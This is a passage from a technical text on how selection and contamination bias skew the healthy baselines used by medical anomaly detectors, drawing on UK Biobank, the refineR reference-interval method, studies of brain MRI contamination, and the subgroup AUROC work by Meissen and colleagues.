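Leaving out difficult cases has a similar effect. Pavlou and colleagues compare studies in which emergency clinicians used ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg. A study that enrolled every eligible patient in turn found that the clinicians detected 70% of clots. Studies that did not enroll patients this way reported 100%, possibly because they left out people who were hard to examine or whose results were ambiguous. Removing poor images from an archive will likewise make a detector seem more accurate than it is.

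Dementia research depends heavily on one such archive, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American study that began in 2004. Its first phase aimed to recruit about 200 people with normal cognition, 400 with mild cognitive impairment and 200 with early Alzheimer's disease. Selecting people by diagnosis would not by itself harm a baseline built from the group with normal cognition, but the study also excluded people with marked signs of depression or of disease in the brain's blood vessels, both of which are common among patients at a memory clinic.

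Hill (2024), in *AI in imaging*, cites a systematic review in which 71% of algorithms for diagnosing or predicting neurodegenerative disease relied on ADNI. The review warned of ethnic and socio-economic bias, and of scans unlike those hospitals routinely make. It also found much lower accuracy in studies that tested their algorithm on independent data, particularly community data. Several things differ in such a test, including the scanner, so spectrum bias probably explains only part of the drop.

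### People who volunteer

An archive of volunteers can also be skewed, even though no doctor had to suspect anything before they joined. UK Biobank, a British study that recruited volunteers from 2006 to 2010 and has followed them since, is a well-measured example. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) reports that the study invited 9,238,453 people aged 40 to 69 and that 503,317 of them (5.45%) took part. The rate was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived. It was 9% among people aged 60 or over and 3% among those aged 40 to 44.

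The people who joined were also healthier than others of their age, which researchers call the healthy-volunteer effect. Fry and colleagues compared the volunteers with national survey data. The row on poor health comes from the census comparison in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*.

| | UK Biobank | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers, men aged 45–54 | 15% | 22% |
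| Obesity, men aged 45–54 | 25.6% | 31.5% |
| Heart or circulatory disease, men aged 45–54 | 4.6% | 10.9% |
| Heart or circulatory disease, women aged 45–54 | 2.4% | 10.3% |
| In poor health, all ages invited | 4.4% | 9.3% |

At ages 70 to 74, the death rate was 46% lower than the national rate among men and 56% lower among women.

The share of White people was less skewed, at 94.6% of participants compared with 91.3% of the same age group in the 2011 census. The skew was much larger for smaller ethnic groups. Only 236 participants were Bangladeshi, about a seventh of the number expected from their share of the census.

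Fry and colleagues argue that a study doesn't need a representative sample to measure, for example, how smoking affects cancer. That may well be true, since such a study compares participants with one another. A baseline is different because it uses the participants' distribution as the standard for everyone else.

The participants who had brain scans were a further selected group. *Quantifying bias in psychological and physical health in the UK Biobank* (Lyall, Quinn and colleagues, 2022) compared the 47,920 participants who had been scanned by January 2021 with the rest. At recruitment, those who later had a scan were on average 1.5 years younger, lived in less deprived areas, smoked less and did better on most cognitive tests. Some people could not be scanned because of a pacemaker or a stent, and others had died before scanning began.

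Lyall and colleagues correctly describe most of the differences as small on the standardised scales they use, but those scales make differences in uncommon diseases look slight. The odds of having diabetes at recruitment were about half as high in the scanned group as in the rest. Selection also weakened some of the relationships that Fry and colleagues hoped would hold. The association between coronary heart disease and slow reactions was about a third as strong among people who later had a scan.

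Roughly one in 190 of the people invited to join UK Biobank had been scanned by 2021. If Bangladeshi participants were scanned at the average rate, about 23 would have had scans, too few to estimate the outer limits of normal for that group.

Builders nevertheless use these scans as a norm. Whitbread, Palmer and Jenkinson (2026), in *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging*, trained a network to learn the joint distribution of up to 200 brain measurements, given age and sex. They kept only participants with complete measurements, which adds one more filter. They set aside 20% of the participants to check the resulting percentiles. This is a sound test of the network, but those participants had passed through the same filters as everyone else, so it shows only whether the percentiles are right for people like them.

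### Where normal records come from

Three common sources of normal records are volunteers, hospital patients whose reports mention no abnormality, and the unaffected parts of sick patients' scans.

For hospital patients, the report is a second filter after the referral, and it can shift the scar's share in the opposite direction. Suppose radiologists mention the harmless lung scar in 80% of the reports on people who have it, and the builder keeps only scans with nothing in the report. Of the 30 healthy people with the scar, 6 remain, alongside the 45 without it. The scar's share is now 12%, close to the true 10%, but only because two large distortions happen to cancel out. If radiologists mentioned the scar in 95% of those reports, its share would be about 3%.

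A report may also leave out a finding because everyone already knows about it. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, note that this can happen with follow-up scans, and that software that extracts labels from the text then records the scan as negative. Sick patients' scans are then filed as normal.

Hospital archives also lack records of people who could not get to a hospital. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) observe that barriers to care keep underserved groups out of "real-world" data, and that the records these groups do have are more often incomplete.

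The unaffected parts of sick patients' scans are convenient to use as normal examples because experts have already marked where the disease is. Many of the apparently normal organs in public CT collections come from such patients. One collection of 41 public scans, made to train software to outline the spleen, comes from people who had received chemotherapy for cancer that had spread to the liver. Some chemotherapy drugs enlarge the spleen, so a detector could learn from these scans that a large spleen is normal. With brain scans, if a builder keeps only the slices that a tumour does not reach, the baseline will contain few examples of the parts of the brain where tumours are common.

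| Source of normal records | Who or what is missing | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | People who are ill, poor or unable to have a scan | In UK Biobank, 97% of those invited in the most deprived areas did not join |
| Hospital patients with nothing reported | Healthy people whom no doctor referred, and patients with harmless findings in their reports | In the invented example, 925 of 1,000 healthy people; in the Danish X-ray study by Plesner and colleagues, the 72% of patients whose X-ray showed some abnormality |
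| Unaffected parts of sick patients' scans | People without the disease, and the places it usually affects | 15 of the 22 larger CT collections consist of patients with a known or suspected tumour |

None of the three is best for every purpose. For the hospital's chest X-ray detector, patients with nothing urgent in their reports are probably closest to the population in the specification, because they were referred in the same way as the people the detector will sort. The same archive would be a poor choice for a screening programme that invites everyone over 50.

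### What the CT collections recorded

Danaei and colleagues found that the CT collections overlap heavily, which limits how far pooling them can fill the gaps. Of the 47,049 scans they contain, only 23,746 are original. In one collection of 1,112 scans, 95% came from earlier collections, as did all of the more than 4,000 public scans in another. About three-quarters of the collections come from North America and Europe, and none come from South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa.

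Three reviewers rated each of the 22 larger collections for seven kinds of bias, using only published documentation. They rated 16 as high-risk for racial bias and 15 as high-risk for selection bias, by which they meant a comparison group that lacks many of the conditions doctors must tell apart from the disease. In their discussion, they write that no collection had a low risk of selection bias, but their table rates three as low-risk. The reviewers agreed well on selection bias but poorly on bias from the period of collection, so their ratings for period are less reliable.

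For someone building a model, the gaps in the documentation matter as much as the ratings. The reviewers could not judge the balance of age and sex in six of the 22 collections, or the period of collection in eight. They could judge race in all but one, but this does not mean that the other 21 recorded it. A collection could be rated high-risk because it came from a single hospital in an area with little racial variety, even if it recorded no patient's race. The review does not count how many collections recorded each patient's race. None of its seven categories covers how patients came to be scanned, so it is unknown how often collections omit this information.

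### Questions to put to an archive

STANDING Together, an international project on health data, offers a way to ask for this information. Alderman and colleagues set out its 29 recommendations, to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Eighteen are for people who document datasets and 11 are for people who use them. The recommendations define a record's "data origin" as the event or setting that first produced it, such as medical care, public health surveillance, research, or a fitness app. If a dataset includes records from another dataset, its documentation should trace them back to that origin. The documentation should also state what information is unavailable, and users should treat the gap as a limitation of the dataset.

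The project's recommendations are meant to prompt inquiry and come with a warning against treating them as a checklist. The questions below apply the same approach to a baseline, with answers for a model trained on UK Biobank's brain scans.

| Question | Answer for the UK Biobank scans |
|---|---|
| Where did the records originate, and did they pass through other datasets? | A research study, with scans from three English centres by 2021 |
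| Why did each person have the scan? | The study invited them; no doctor had to suspect an illness |
| How many people dropped out at each step, and from which groups? | 9.2 million invited, 503,317 joined, 47,920 scanned; Fry and colleagues give rates by age, sex, region and deprivation |
| Which rules removed people or images? | Safety rules for MRI; Whitbread and colleagues also removed incomplete records |
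| Which characteristics are on record, and for whom are they blank? | Age, sex, ethnicity, education and deprivation, among others; 2,778 participants in the full cohort gave no usable answer on ethnicity |
| What made a record count as normal? | For Whitbread and colleagues, membership of the scanned cohort and complete data |
| Could a harmless feature have changed someone's chance of entry? | Yes, a pacemaker or stent could prevent a scan |

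The last question is the hardest, because people who never entered an archive left no records in it. The 30% and 5% in the lung-scar example are invented. A hospital could estimate the real figures only by scanning a random sample of local people or by finding a survey that had done so. Fry and colleagues could measure UK Biobank's skew because a census and national health surveys already existed, and because the study had permission to keep a few facts about the people who did not join. A builder with such outside figures can use weights to correct part of the skew. A hospital planning to build a baseline can start by recording why each patient was sent for a scan.

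## Building the baseline when healthy and sick records are mixed

An archive drawn from the right people can still include sick people among its normal records. In an invented example, healthy people average 100 on a blood test and sick people average 130, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. If the archive contains only healthy people, flagging the highest 2.5% of results sets the upper limit at about 119.6. If 10% of the "normal" records come from sick people, the same rule sets the limit at about 136.8. That is above the sick average of 130, so a typical sick person would be classified as normal.

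| Sick share of the "normal" records | Upper limit | Sick people flagged | Healthy people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 119.6 | 85% | 2.5% |
| 3% | 125.7 | 67% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 136.8 | 25% | 0.01% |

Contamination is hard to notice in use because doctors see fewer false alarms, and missed patients trigger no alarm to check. The number of missed patients depends partly on how the builder sets the limit. Fitting a single bell curve to the archive with 10% sick records gives an upper limit of 129.4, which still misses nearly half of the sick.

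### Recruiting healthy people or starting from patients

Medical laboratories have worked on this problem since at least the 1960s, because doctors compare most blood test results with a *reference interval*, the range that contains the middle 95% of healthy results. With the direct method, a laboratory recruits at least 120 people who meet its criteria for health, tests them, and uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of their results as the interval's limits.

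*refineR* (Ammer, Schützenmeister and colleagues, 2021) lists the drawbacks of recruiting healthy people. Recruitment is slow and expensive, and each age group or sex that needs its own interval needs its own recruits. Taking blood from healthy children raises ethical problems. Doctors do not agree on who counts as healthy, and recruits such as blood donors may be "super-healthy" compared with the people a hospital tests. The sample is also small, and of 120 people only about three lie beyond each limit.

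Indirect methods use the routine results already in a laboratory's database, including those from sick patients, to estimate the distribution of results from healthy people. They are cheap and can draw on many thousands of results, but they are still subject to referral bias.

In the invented archive with 10% sick records, only about one in 800 results near 100 belongs to a sick person, compared with one in three near 120. The peak and left side of the healthy curve therefore contain almost no sick records. If healthy results follow a bell curve, we can use those parts to estimate where the curve should end on the right, where sick records are mixed in.

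### How refineR finds the healthy curve

refineR, the free program that Ammer and colleagues wrote, relies on three assumptions. Most of the results are healthy. Some range of values contains almost no sick results. And the healthy results follow a bell curve after a Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each result x with

y = (x^λ − 1) / λ, or y = log x when λ = 0

When λ is 1, the curve keeps its shape. Lower values of λ pull in a long right tail, which many blood tests have. The program assumes nothing about where the sick results lie or what shape they form. It then works as follows:

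1. It finds the main peak in the data, meaning the one with the largest area and not necessarily the tallest. The peak's centre gives a range of plausible values for the mean μ, and its width gives one for the standard deviation σ. For λ, the program always searches between 0 and 1.5.
2. It sorts the results around that peak into a histogram.
3. For one combination of λ, μ and σ, it calculates how many healthy results each bar of the histogram should contain. It scales these numbers by P, the estimated share of healthy results.
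4. It keeps the bars whose actual counts are close to the prediction. The permitted band is lopsided, because sick results can only add to a bar.
5. It scores the combination by how likely the counts in those bars would be if the curve were right, giving more credit to well-filled bars. It repeats this for many combinations, then searches more finely around the best ones.
6. It takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the best healthy curve as the reference interval.

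At no point does refineR have to decide whether a particular patient is healthy. It needs only the shape of the healthy group.

### How accurate it is

To test the program against known answers, Ammer and colleagues simulated results for six blood tests and added results representing sick patients in different amounts and positions. They counted how many estimated limits came within a tolerance based on natural biological variation and measurement error.

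| Method | Limits within tolerance | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| refineR | 82.5% | 2.77% |
| kosmic, an earlier indirect method | 70.8% | 5.78% |
| Direct method, 120 people | 67.4% | 5.57% |
| Direct method, 400 people | 90.1% | 3.14% |

refineR did best on lopsided distributions. For thyroid-stimulating hormone, 98.7% of its limits were within tolerance, compared with 85% for the direct method with 400 people. It did worst on haemoglobin, at 65.7%, where healthy results nearly follow a bell curve and even 120 recruits gave better limits.

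The comparison favours refineR in one respect, because the simulated healthy results came from the same family of curves that the program assumes. It also favours the direct method, because the simulated recruits were a random sample of perfectly healthy people, which no laboratory can obtain. Ammer and colleagues also ran refineR on real results from a German children's hospital, and its intervals were comparable to those in published direct studies. That is weaker evidence, since the published studies differed considerably from one another.

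### Two Turkish laboratories

In two studies from February 2026, laboratories applied these methods to their own patients. In *Indirect estimation of serum enzymes reference intervals in adults*, Yıldız, Arslan and Köseoğlu (2026) analysed eight enzymes in outpatients at a university hospital in western Turkey. They ran refineR and a simpler program, reflimR, and compared the resulting intervals with the manufacturer's limits and with earlier direct studies of Turkish adults. They cite two conditions for using refineR, that fewer than 30% of the results come from sick patients and that there are more than 1,000 results. Their data met the first condition for every enzyme and the second for nearly all.

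The two programs agreed at least roughly on 23 of 26 limits. One of the exceptions was the upper limit for gamma-glutamyl transferase (GGT), a liver enzyme. For men, refineR estimated it at 43.7 units per litre and reflimR at 52.2. The manufacturer's limit was 61, and the direct studies gave 70 or 78, depending on the calculation. A man's result of 50 would be abnormal by refineR's limit and normal by all the others. Yıldız and colleagues point out that GGT varies between populations depending on alcohol use and metabolic health. This may explain why the limits from their patients differed from those in the direct studies, but not why the two programs differed, since both analysed the same patients.

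*Verification of reference intervals for routine biochemical tests using the reflimR* (Deniz and Demirelce, 2026) analyzed 694,869 results from 19 tests in Istanbul, after removing records likely to come from sick people. Deniz and Demirelce kept only each person's first result for a given test, on the grounds that repeated testing suggests illness, and left out departments such as intensive care, oncology, endocrinology and the obesity clinic. They then used reflimR to check 76 limits, most of them the manufacturer's, which came from North American and Western European populations. The check accepted 40, marked 21 for further review and rejected 15.

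refineR served as a cross-check and mostly agreed, but for alanine aminotransferase (ALT), another liver enzyme, reflimR's upper limit for men was 16.9% higher. The choice of departments also affects the answer. Someone with obesity who attends the obesity clinic is outside this baseline, while someone of the same weight who attends the eye clinic is inside it.

### When refineR fails

refineR looks for the peak with the largest area, so if most patients have a disease that shifts their results, it may take the diseased peak for the healthy one. In the simulations by Ammer and colleagues, the estimates drifted further from the truth as the sick share approached 60%. They generally remained usable if the sick results lay well away from the healthy ones.

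The healthy baseline is harder to recover when healthy and sick results overlap. Suppose sick people in the invented example averaged 110 instead of 130. If they made up 10% of the archive, the mixture would have a mean of 101 and a standard deviation of 10.4, and its histogram would look almost exactly like that of a single healthy group. No program could reliably recover the healthy curve from that histogram. In the simulations, refineR did poorly when the two groups overlapped heavily and at least 20% of the results came from sick people.

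The method can also go wrong when nobody is sick, if the healthy group consists of several populations. Ammer and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated only homogeneous populations. Kalaria, Lawson and colleagues (2024), in *Age-specific Reference Intervals of Abbott Intact PTH*, used refineR on 5,935 English results for parathyroid hormone, which regulates calcium in the blood. They first selected people with adequate kidney function, adequate vitamin D and normal calcium. The upper limit rose from 8.6 picomoles per litre at ages 18 to 45 to 12.3 at ages 81 to 95. For all ages together it was 11.2, so a 30-year-old with a result of 10 would be below the general limit but above the limit for their own age. refineR classed 95.3% of the pooled results as healthy, so its output did not reveal the problem.

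Such differences affect diagnoses. An earlier study at the same laboratory used the manufacturer's upper limit of 7.2 and identified 55 patients with a form of overactive parathyroid in which calcium stays normal. Only 22 of them exceeded the new limit for their age. Age explains only part of this drop, because even the youngest group's new limit is well above 7.2. Whether the rise with age is harmless is a medical question that refineR can't settle.

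### Where the 3% figure comes from

refineR can draw a histogram because a blood test gives one number. A brain scan gives hundreds of thousands, and nobody knows what curve the healthy ones should follow. Builders of image detectors therefore depend more heavily on clean training data, but Mahé and colleagues found that studies were inconsistent in reporting how they had screened their healthy scans. They also warn that as little as 3% contamination can significantly degrade a detector.

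That figure comes from an experiment by Behrendt, Bengs and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI using Deep Learning*. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds an image, on 600 healthy scans from two public collections. They then repeated the training with brain tumour scans mixed in, and tested each version on 160 other tumour scans and 320 healthy ones.

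| Tumour scans in the training set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.935 |
| About 3% | 0.889 |
| About 6% | 0.835 |
| About 12% | 0.804 |

With 3% contamination, a healthy scan scored higher than a tumour scan in about 11% of pairs, up from 7%. The rebuilt images show that this happened because, as the share of tumour scans grew, the network learned to rebuild tumours as well as healthy tissue, so the difference between the original and the rebuilt image shrank.

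This is good evidence that a few sick scans can do harm, but 3% is not a general threshold. The experiment used one simple network and one disease. All the tumour scans came from a single collection, and the healthy ones came from others, so the network may also have learned how that collection's scans look, which would exaggerate the effect. In a hospital archive, the overlooked sick scans would show many diseases, often subtler than a tumour.

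### Removing suspect scans during training

Behrendt and colleagues also tested a way of training on a contaminated archive. It relies on the network learning common patterns first, so that early in training it rebuilds the few sick scans worse than the healthy ones. After every five passes through the data, the method removes each scan whose error exceeds

γ · (average error of the training set)

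where γ is a number the builder chooses, between 1.3 and 1.5 in the experiment. After 50 passes and again after 100, the method resets the network, so that it forgets what it learned from scans since removed. Training then continues for another 400 passes, with further removals.

The method clearly improved detection when 6% or 12% of the scans showed tumours, but made little difference at 3%. At every setting, it removed more healthy scans than sick ones. Some of these healthy scans came from older people, whose brains vary more in appearance, so removing scans to reduce contamination can make the archive's skew worse.

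Most cleaning methods share this weakness because they assume that normal records are numerous and alike, while abnormal ones are few and varied. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) state this assumption openly in *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection*. Their method trains separate models on parts of the archive and pools the scores to decide which images to drop. In a skewed archive, healthy people from a rarely recorded group are also few, so their images are at risk of removal. Images of a common disease filed as normal, like the worn joints in the limb X-rays, are numerous and consistent, so they are likely to stay.

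In the earlier example of two healthy groups, deleting every record outside the pooled limits would remove group B's records at more than twice the rate of group A's. The next baseline would then fit group B even less well.

How much a builder removes also matters. If the blood-test archive contained no sick people and a cautious builder deleted the highest 10% of results anyway, the new upper limit would be 111.6, and the detector would flag 12% of healthy people instead of 2.5%. *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that some earlier methods need the contaminated share in advance, which builders rarely know. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need that number. It tracks how closely each record resembles its rebuilt version early in training and deletes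 records that fall in sparsely populated regions, so it still deletes records for being rare.

*SoftPatch+* (2024) discards only the suspicious patches of an image and keeps the rest in the memory bank, which wastes less data than discarding the whole scan. It could still discard a rare but harmless feature.

When an archive may be skewed, it is probably safest to let software rank the records and have a person decide which to keep. *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* supports this by sorting the training images so that an annotator can check the most suspicious first. Behrendt and colleagues suggest that experts inspect the scans their method removes, since these can reveal an imbalance in age or scanner. If most of the suspicious scans come from healthy people over 75, the archive needs more scans from that age group.

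### Checking how a model restores an image

After training, a builder can directly test what the model has learned as normal by having it restore images and measuring how well it preserves healthy tissue and replaces lesions. Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, propose three measures, each running from 0 to 1. No single measure is enough, because a model that copies its input preserves healthy tissue but also leaves lesions in place.

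| Measure | What it compares | Score for a model that copies its input |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration Quality Index (RQI) | Healthy scans the model has not seen, before and after restoration | 1 |
| Anomaly to Healthy Index (AHI) | A set of restored sick scans and a set of healthy scans | 0 |
| Healthy Conservation and Anomaly Correction Index (CACI) | The change inside a lesion and the change outside it | 0 |

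The RQI uses a measure of visual similarity that agrees well with human judgement. The AHI uses a statistical distance between whole sets of images:

AHI = 1 − (d_restored − d_healthy) / (d_sick − d_healthy)

Each d is the distance from the healthy training scans to one of three sets: the restored sick scans, healthy scans the model has not seen, and the sick scans before restoration. If these distances are 55, 40 and 100, the AHI is 1 − (55 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 0.75.

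For the CACI, let a be the similarity between the original and restored images in healthy tissue, and b their similarity within the lesion. The index is the harmonic mean of a and a − b, so it is high only if both terms are high. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, it is about 0.55.

Bercea and colleagues compared 14 models on brain scans with 171 abnormalities. A plain autoencoder scored high on the restoration quality index (RQI) because it reproduced whatever it received, but it detected only 25 of the abnormalities. AutoDDPM, which picks out regions likely to be abnormal and regenerates them, detected the most, at 159, and also did well on the study's three measures together.

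Sixteen radiologists, 13 of them still in training, then rated real and restored images without knowing which was which. The RQI agreed closely with their ratings of realism and quality, and the AHI agreed somewhat less well with their ratings of health. The study could not test the CACI this way, because that would have required showing each image beside its restored version. The radiologists' health ratings also varied for real scans with no marked abnormality, so even the healthy reference images were open to dispute.

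The radiologists rated the RA model's images about as healthy as real ones, but its AHI was only 0.16, compared with 0.49 for AutoDDPM, because its images were too similar to each other. Such similarity is a warning sign in a baseline, because a model that turns every brain into much the same healthy brain will also erase harmless differences between people and flag them as anomalies.

These measures depend on the archive, however. The AHI uses the healthy training scans as its standard, so a model trained only on young volunteers could make an old brain look young and still score well. The CACI needs lesions outlined by an expert, so it can't test for diseases that nobody has marked. If scans showing a disease are available, a simpler check is to have the model restore some of them and see whether the signs of disease disappear. The contaminated autoencoders in Behrendt and colleagues' experiment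 would have failed this check because the tumours remained visible.

### Altering a flagged image until it passes

A builder can also ask what would have to change for a flagged image to count as normal. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) defines a counterfactual as an altered image that the detector scores as normal and that differs as little as possible from the original.

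In one experiment, the normal images were red digits of any kind and the digit one in any colour. A green seven was therefore abnormal, and either turning it red or turning it into a one would make it normal. The counterfactuals showed both changes, while a heatmap, the usual form of explanation, highlighted the bar of the seven and did not show that colour mattered.

Liznerski and colleagues produce them by training a second network that receives the image, a target score and the number of the version to generate. The training penalises images that look unrealistic, miss the target score or differ from the original more than necessary, and it rewards versions that differ from one another. The detectors could hardly distinguish the generated photographs and road signs from real normal images, but they still rated some of the plain handwritten digits as abnormal.

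The method also revealed a bias in a classifier that Liznerski and colleagues trained on the same normal digits, with only blue digits as examples of anomalies. Its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.98 for a detector trained with a broad set of other images as anomalies. For most digits that were not blue, the counterfactuals no longer looked like normal digits, a sign that the classifier had learned to detect blue.

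In medicine, a counterfactual could show that a baseline skews too young. If a detector flags a healthy 80-year-old's brain scan but passes it once the fluid-filled spaces are shrunk to the size usual at 40, age triggered the alarm. Liznerski and colleagues did not test medical images, though, and their results were weakest for the one detector trained only on normal images, as most of the brain-scan detectors are. That detector's counterfactuals were sometimes just copies of the flagged image.

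Even a clear counterfactual shows only which feature raised the score, so a doctor still has to judge whether that feature is a sign of disease. The method also starts from images the detector has flagged, so it can't reveal the diseased images that the detector passes because of contamination. To find those, a builder needs patients whose illness was established without relying on the archive's labels.

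## Measuring how a group's share of the archive changes its scores

Inspecting images one at a time can reveal that age or colour triggered an alarm, but not how many healthy people from a group the detector will flag, or how that number would change if the archive held more people from that group. A builder can measure both by training the same detector many times on archives that differ only in their mix of people. Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) trained 1,560 models this way on chest X-rays in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*.

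### Changing one group's share at a time

They used three large public archives from American hospitals.

| Archive | Hospital | Years | X-rays | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2011–2016 | 371,110 | 65,079 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 |

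In all three, software had read the radiologists' reports and labelled each X-ray with the findings they mentioned, or with "no finding" or "normal". Meissen and colleagues treated the X-rays without a finding as healthy and all others as diseased. They compared men with women, people aged up to 31 with people aged 61 or over, and Black with White patients. The race comparison used only the Boston archive, because Stanford's would have left about 500 images for training. Each comparison had three steps:

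1. They set aside test X-rays, half healthy and half diseased, with equal numbers from both groups.
2. From the remaining healthy X-rays they drew training sets of identical size, in which one group's share ran from 0 to 100%.
3. They trained a detector on each set ten times, with a different random seed each time.

The training sets were all the same size, so every woman added to one replaced a man. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the mix of women and men, not of having more data. The main detector was a type of autoencoder that had come first in a recent comparison of methods, and the researchers repeated the experiment with the method that came second.

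### An AUROC for one group

An ordinary AUROC for women compares sick women with healthy women. Meissen and colleagues object that a detector normally applies one threshold to everybody. If all of a group's scores run high, its healthy members will suffer false alarms even when its sick members score higher still. Their *subgroup AUROC* instead compares the healthy members of a group with sick people from the whole population:

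sAUROC(s) = ∫₀¹ TPR_P( FPR_s⁻¹(x) ) dx

TPR_P(t) is the share of all sick people in the population P who score above a threshold t, and FPR_s(t) is the share of healthy people in group s who score above it. FPR_s⁻¹(x) is the threshold at which FPR_s equals x. The result is the chance that a random sick person, from any group, scores higher than a random healthy member of group s.

Here is an invented example with eight people.

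| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of healthy people | 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| Scores of sick people | 8, 9 | 3, 6 |
| Ordinary AUROC | 1 | 1 |
| Subgroup AUROC | 0.75 | 1 |

The four sick people score 3, 6, 8 and 9. Comparing each of them with each healthy member of group A gives eight pairs, and the sick person scores higher in six, so the subgroup AUROC is 6/8. When they are compared with the healthy members of group B, the sick person scores higher in all eight pairs. The ordinary AUROC is perfect for both groups, so it doesn't show that a threshold low enough to catch all four sick people also flags both healthy members of group A.

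### A nearly straight line

A group's subgroup AUROC rose almost in a straight line with its share of the training set. The correlation averaged 0.979 in the experiments on sex and 0.971 in those on age, where 1 is a perfect line. Going from a training set with no members of a group to one with only that group raised its subgroup AUROC by an average of about 0.089 for women, 0.074 for young people, 0.050 for men and 0.040 for older people. The relationship was also linear for the runner-up detector.

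A builder could therefore train only two models, one without the group and one on that group alone, and predict the result for any mix in between. These predictions were off by 0.006 on average for sex and for age, which is small compared with changes of 0.04 to 0.09.

The relationship need not be a straight line, though. In the earlier example of one measurement in two healthy groups, raising group B's share from 0 to 50% would cut its false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 5%, but raising it further to 100% would leave the rate at 5%. The straight-line result comes from two detectors and three archives, so a builder with a different detector should train a few models at intermediate shares to check whether it holds.

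The relationship was weaker for race. The correlation averaged 0.682 but varied widely, and for White patients alone it was 0.398. The average prediction error was only 0.0045, possibly because there was little change to predict. The slope was steeper for Black patients than for White patients. The archives held too few X-rays of Asian and Latin American patients to test those groups.

### Equal shares did not give equal results

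When the training set was half men and half women, the subgroup AUROC on ChestX-ray14 was 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. It was also higher for men on the other two archives. The age gap varied in direction. AUROC was higher for young people than for older people on MIMIC-CXR (0.73 against 0.63), but higher for older people on the other two archives. With the main detector, race was the only attribute for which equal shares left no significant gap.

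Men and women scored the same when women made up 70% of the training set on CheXpert and 80% on MIMIC-CXR. On ChestX-ray14, the fairest training set contained only women, and the average slopes suggest that even this could not close the whole gap. Moving from half women to only women would raise women's score by about 0.045 and lower men's by 0.025, closing 0.07 of a 0.11 gap.

The gaps were also wider for people who belonged to two disadvantaged groups at once. When Meissen and colleagues trained on the Boston hospital's own mix of patients, scores were higher for men than for women by 0.042 among the young and by 0.085 among the old. Older women had the lowest scores, about 0.04 lower than the separate gaps for sex and age would predict if they added up. An auditor who checked sex and age one at a time would miss this extra gap.

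### What the measure leaves out

The figures of 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women compare healthy people of each sex with the same pool of sick people. The gap can therefore only come from the healthy people, with healthy women receiving higher anomaly scores than healthy men. The measure can't establish that disease is detected better in men, although Meissen and colleagues sometimes describe such gaps that way.

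Subgroup AUROC can even favour a group whose illness the detector misses. In the example with eight people, if the detector flags every score above 4.5, it misses one of the two sick people in group B, even though that group's subgroup AUROC is perfect. If the detector could not detect illness in group B at all, so that the group's sick members scored 1 and 2 like its healthy ones, group B's subgroup AUROC would fall to 0.75. Group A's would fall to 0.5, although the detector would still separate that group's sick and healthy members perfectly.

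This happens because the measure is a weighted average:

sAUROC(s) = Σ_g w_g · P(a sick member of g scores above a healthy member of s)

Here w_g is the share of all sick people who belong to group g. If group B makes up 5% of the sick people in a test, the detector's success rate at finding illness in group B counts for only 5% of the test's overall result.

Real models show signs of the same pattern. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers for chest X-rays. The race group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, meaning the classifiers flagged the smallest share of its sick members. Such a group would look good if only false alarms were measured.

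The subgroup AUROC is still a reasonable summary of false alarms, which Meissen and colleagues considered the most relevant error for an anomaly detector. An auditor should report four things alongside it for each group.

| What to report | In the example, with flags above 4.5 |
|---|---|
| False-alarm rate at the threshold in use | 50% in group A, 0% in group B |
| Share of sick people flagged at that threshold | 100% in group A, 50% in group B |
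| Ordinary AUROC within the group | 1 in both, so the detector can rank each group correctly and the threshold causes the errors |
| Numbers of healthy and sick patients, with margins of error | Two and two, far too few for any conclusion |

The numbers should be counts of patients, because one patient can have many X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues found that treating each image as a separate patient made chance gaps in false-alarm rate look less than half their true size.

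An auditor also has to report the threshold and the number of alarms it produces, because the threshold can greatly affect how many findings a model misses. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the VinDr-CXR archive of chest X-rays, then changed only the thresholds for rare findings, not the scores. The share of rare findings that the classifier missed fell from 47% to 27% overall, and from 51% to 16% in the sex group with the most misses, while the number of rare findings it reported rose from about 5 to 39 per 100 X-rays. Measures based on ranking did not change.

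Such evidence can rest on little data. Pham and colleagues' test set held between 3 and 19 cases of each rare finding, only 49% of the images had a usable record of sex, and age was missing for 69%. They rightly call their figures for single diseases low-resolution signals.

### Four proposed causes

If a gap remains when groups have equal shares, something besides rarity must make a group look abnormal. Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, looked for such causes in 63,233 face photographs from two collections, CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild. The collections use 111 tags in all, such as "beard" and "eyeglasses". For each tag, they measured how often a detector flagged people with the tag and people without it, then divided the higher rate by the lower.

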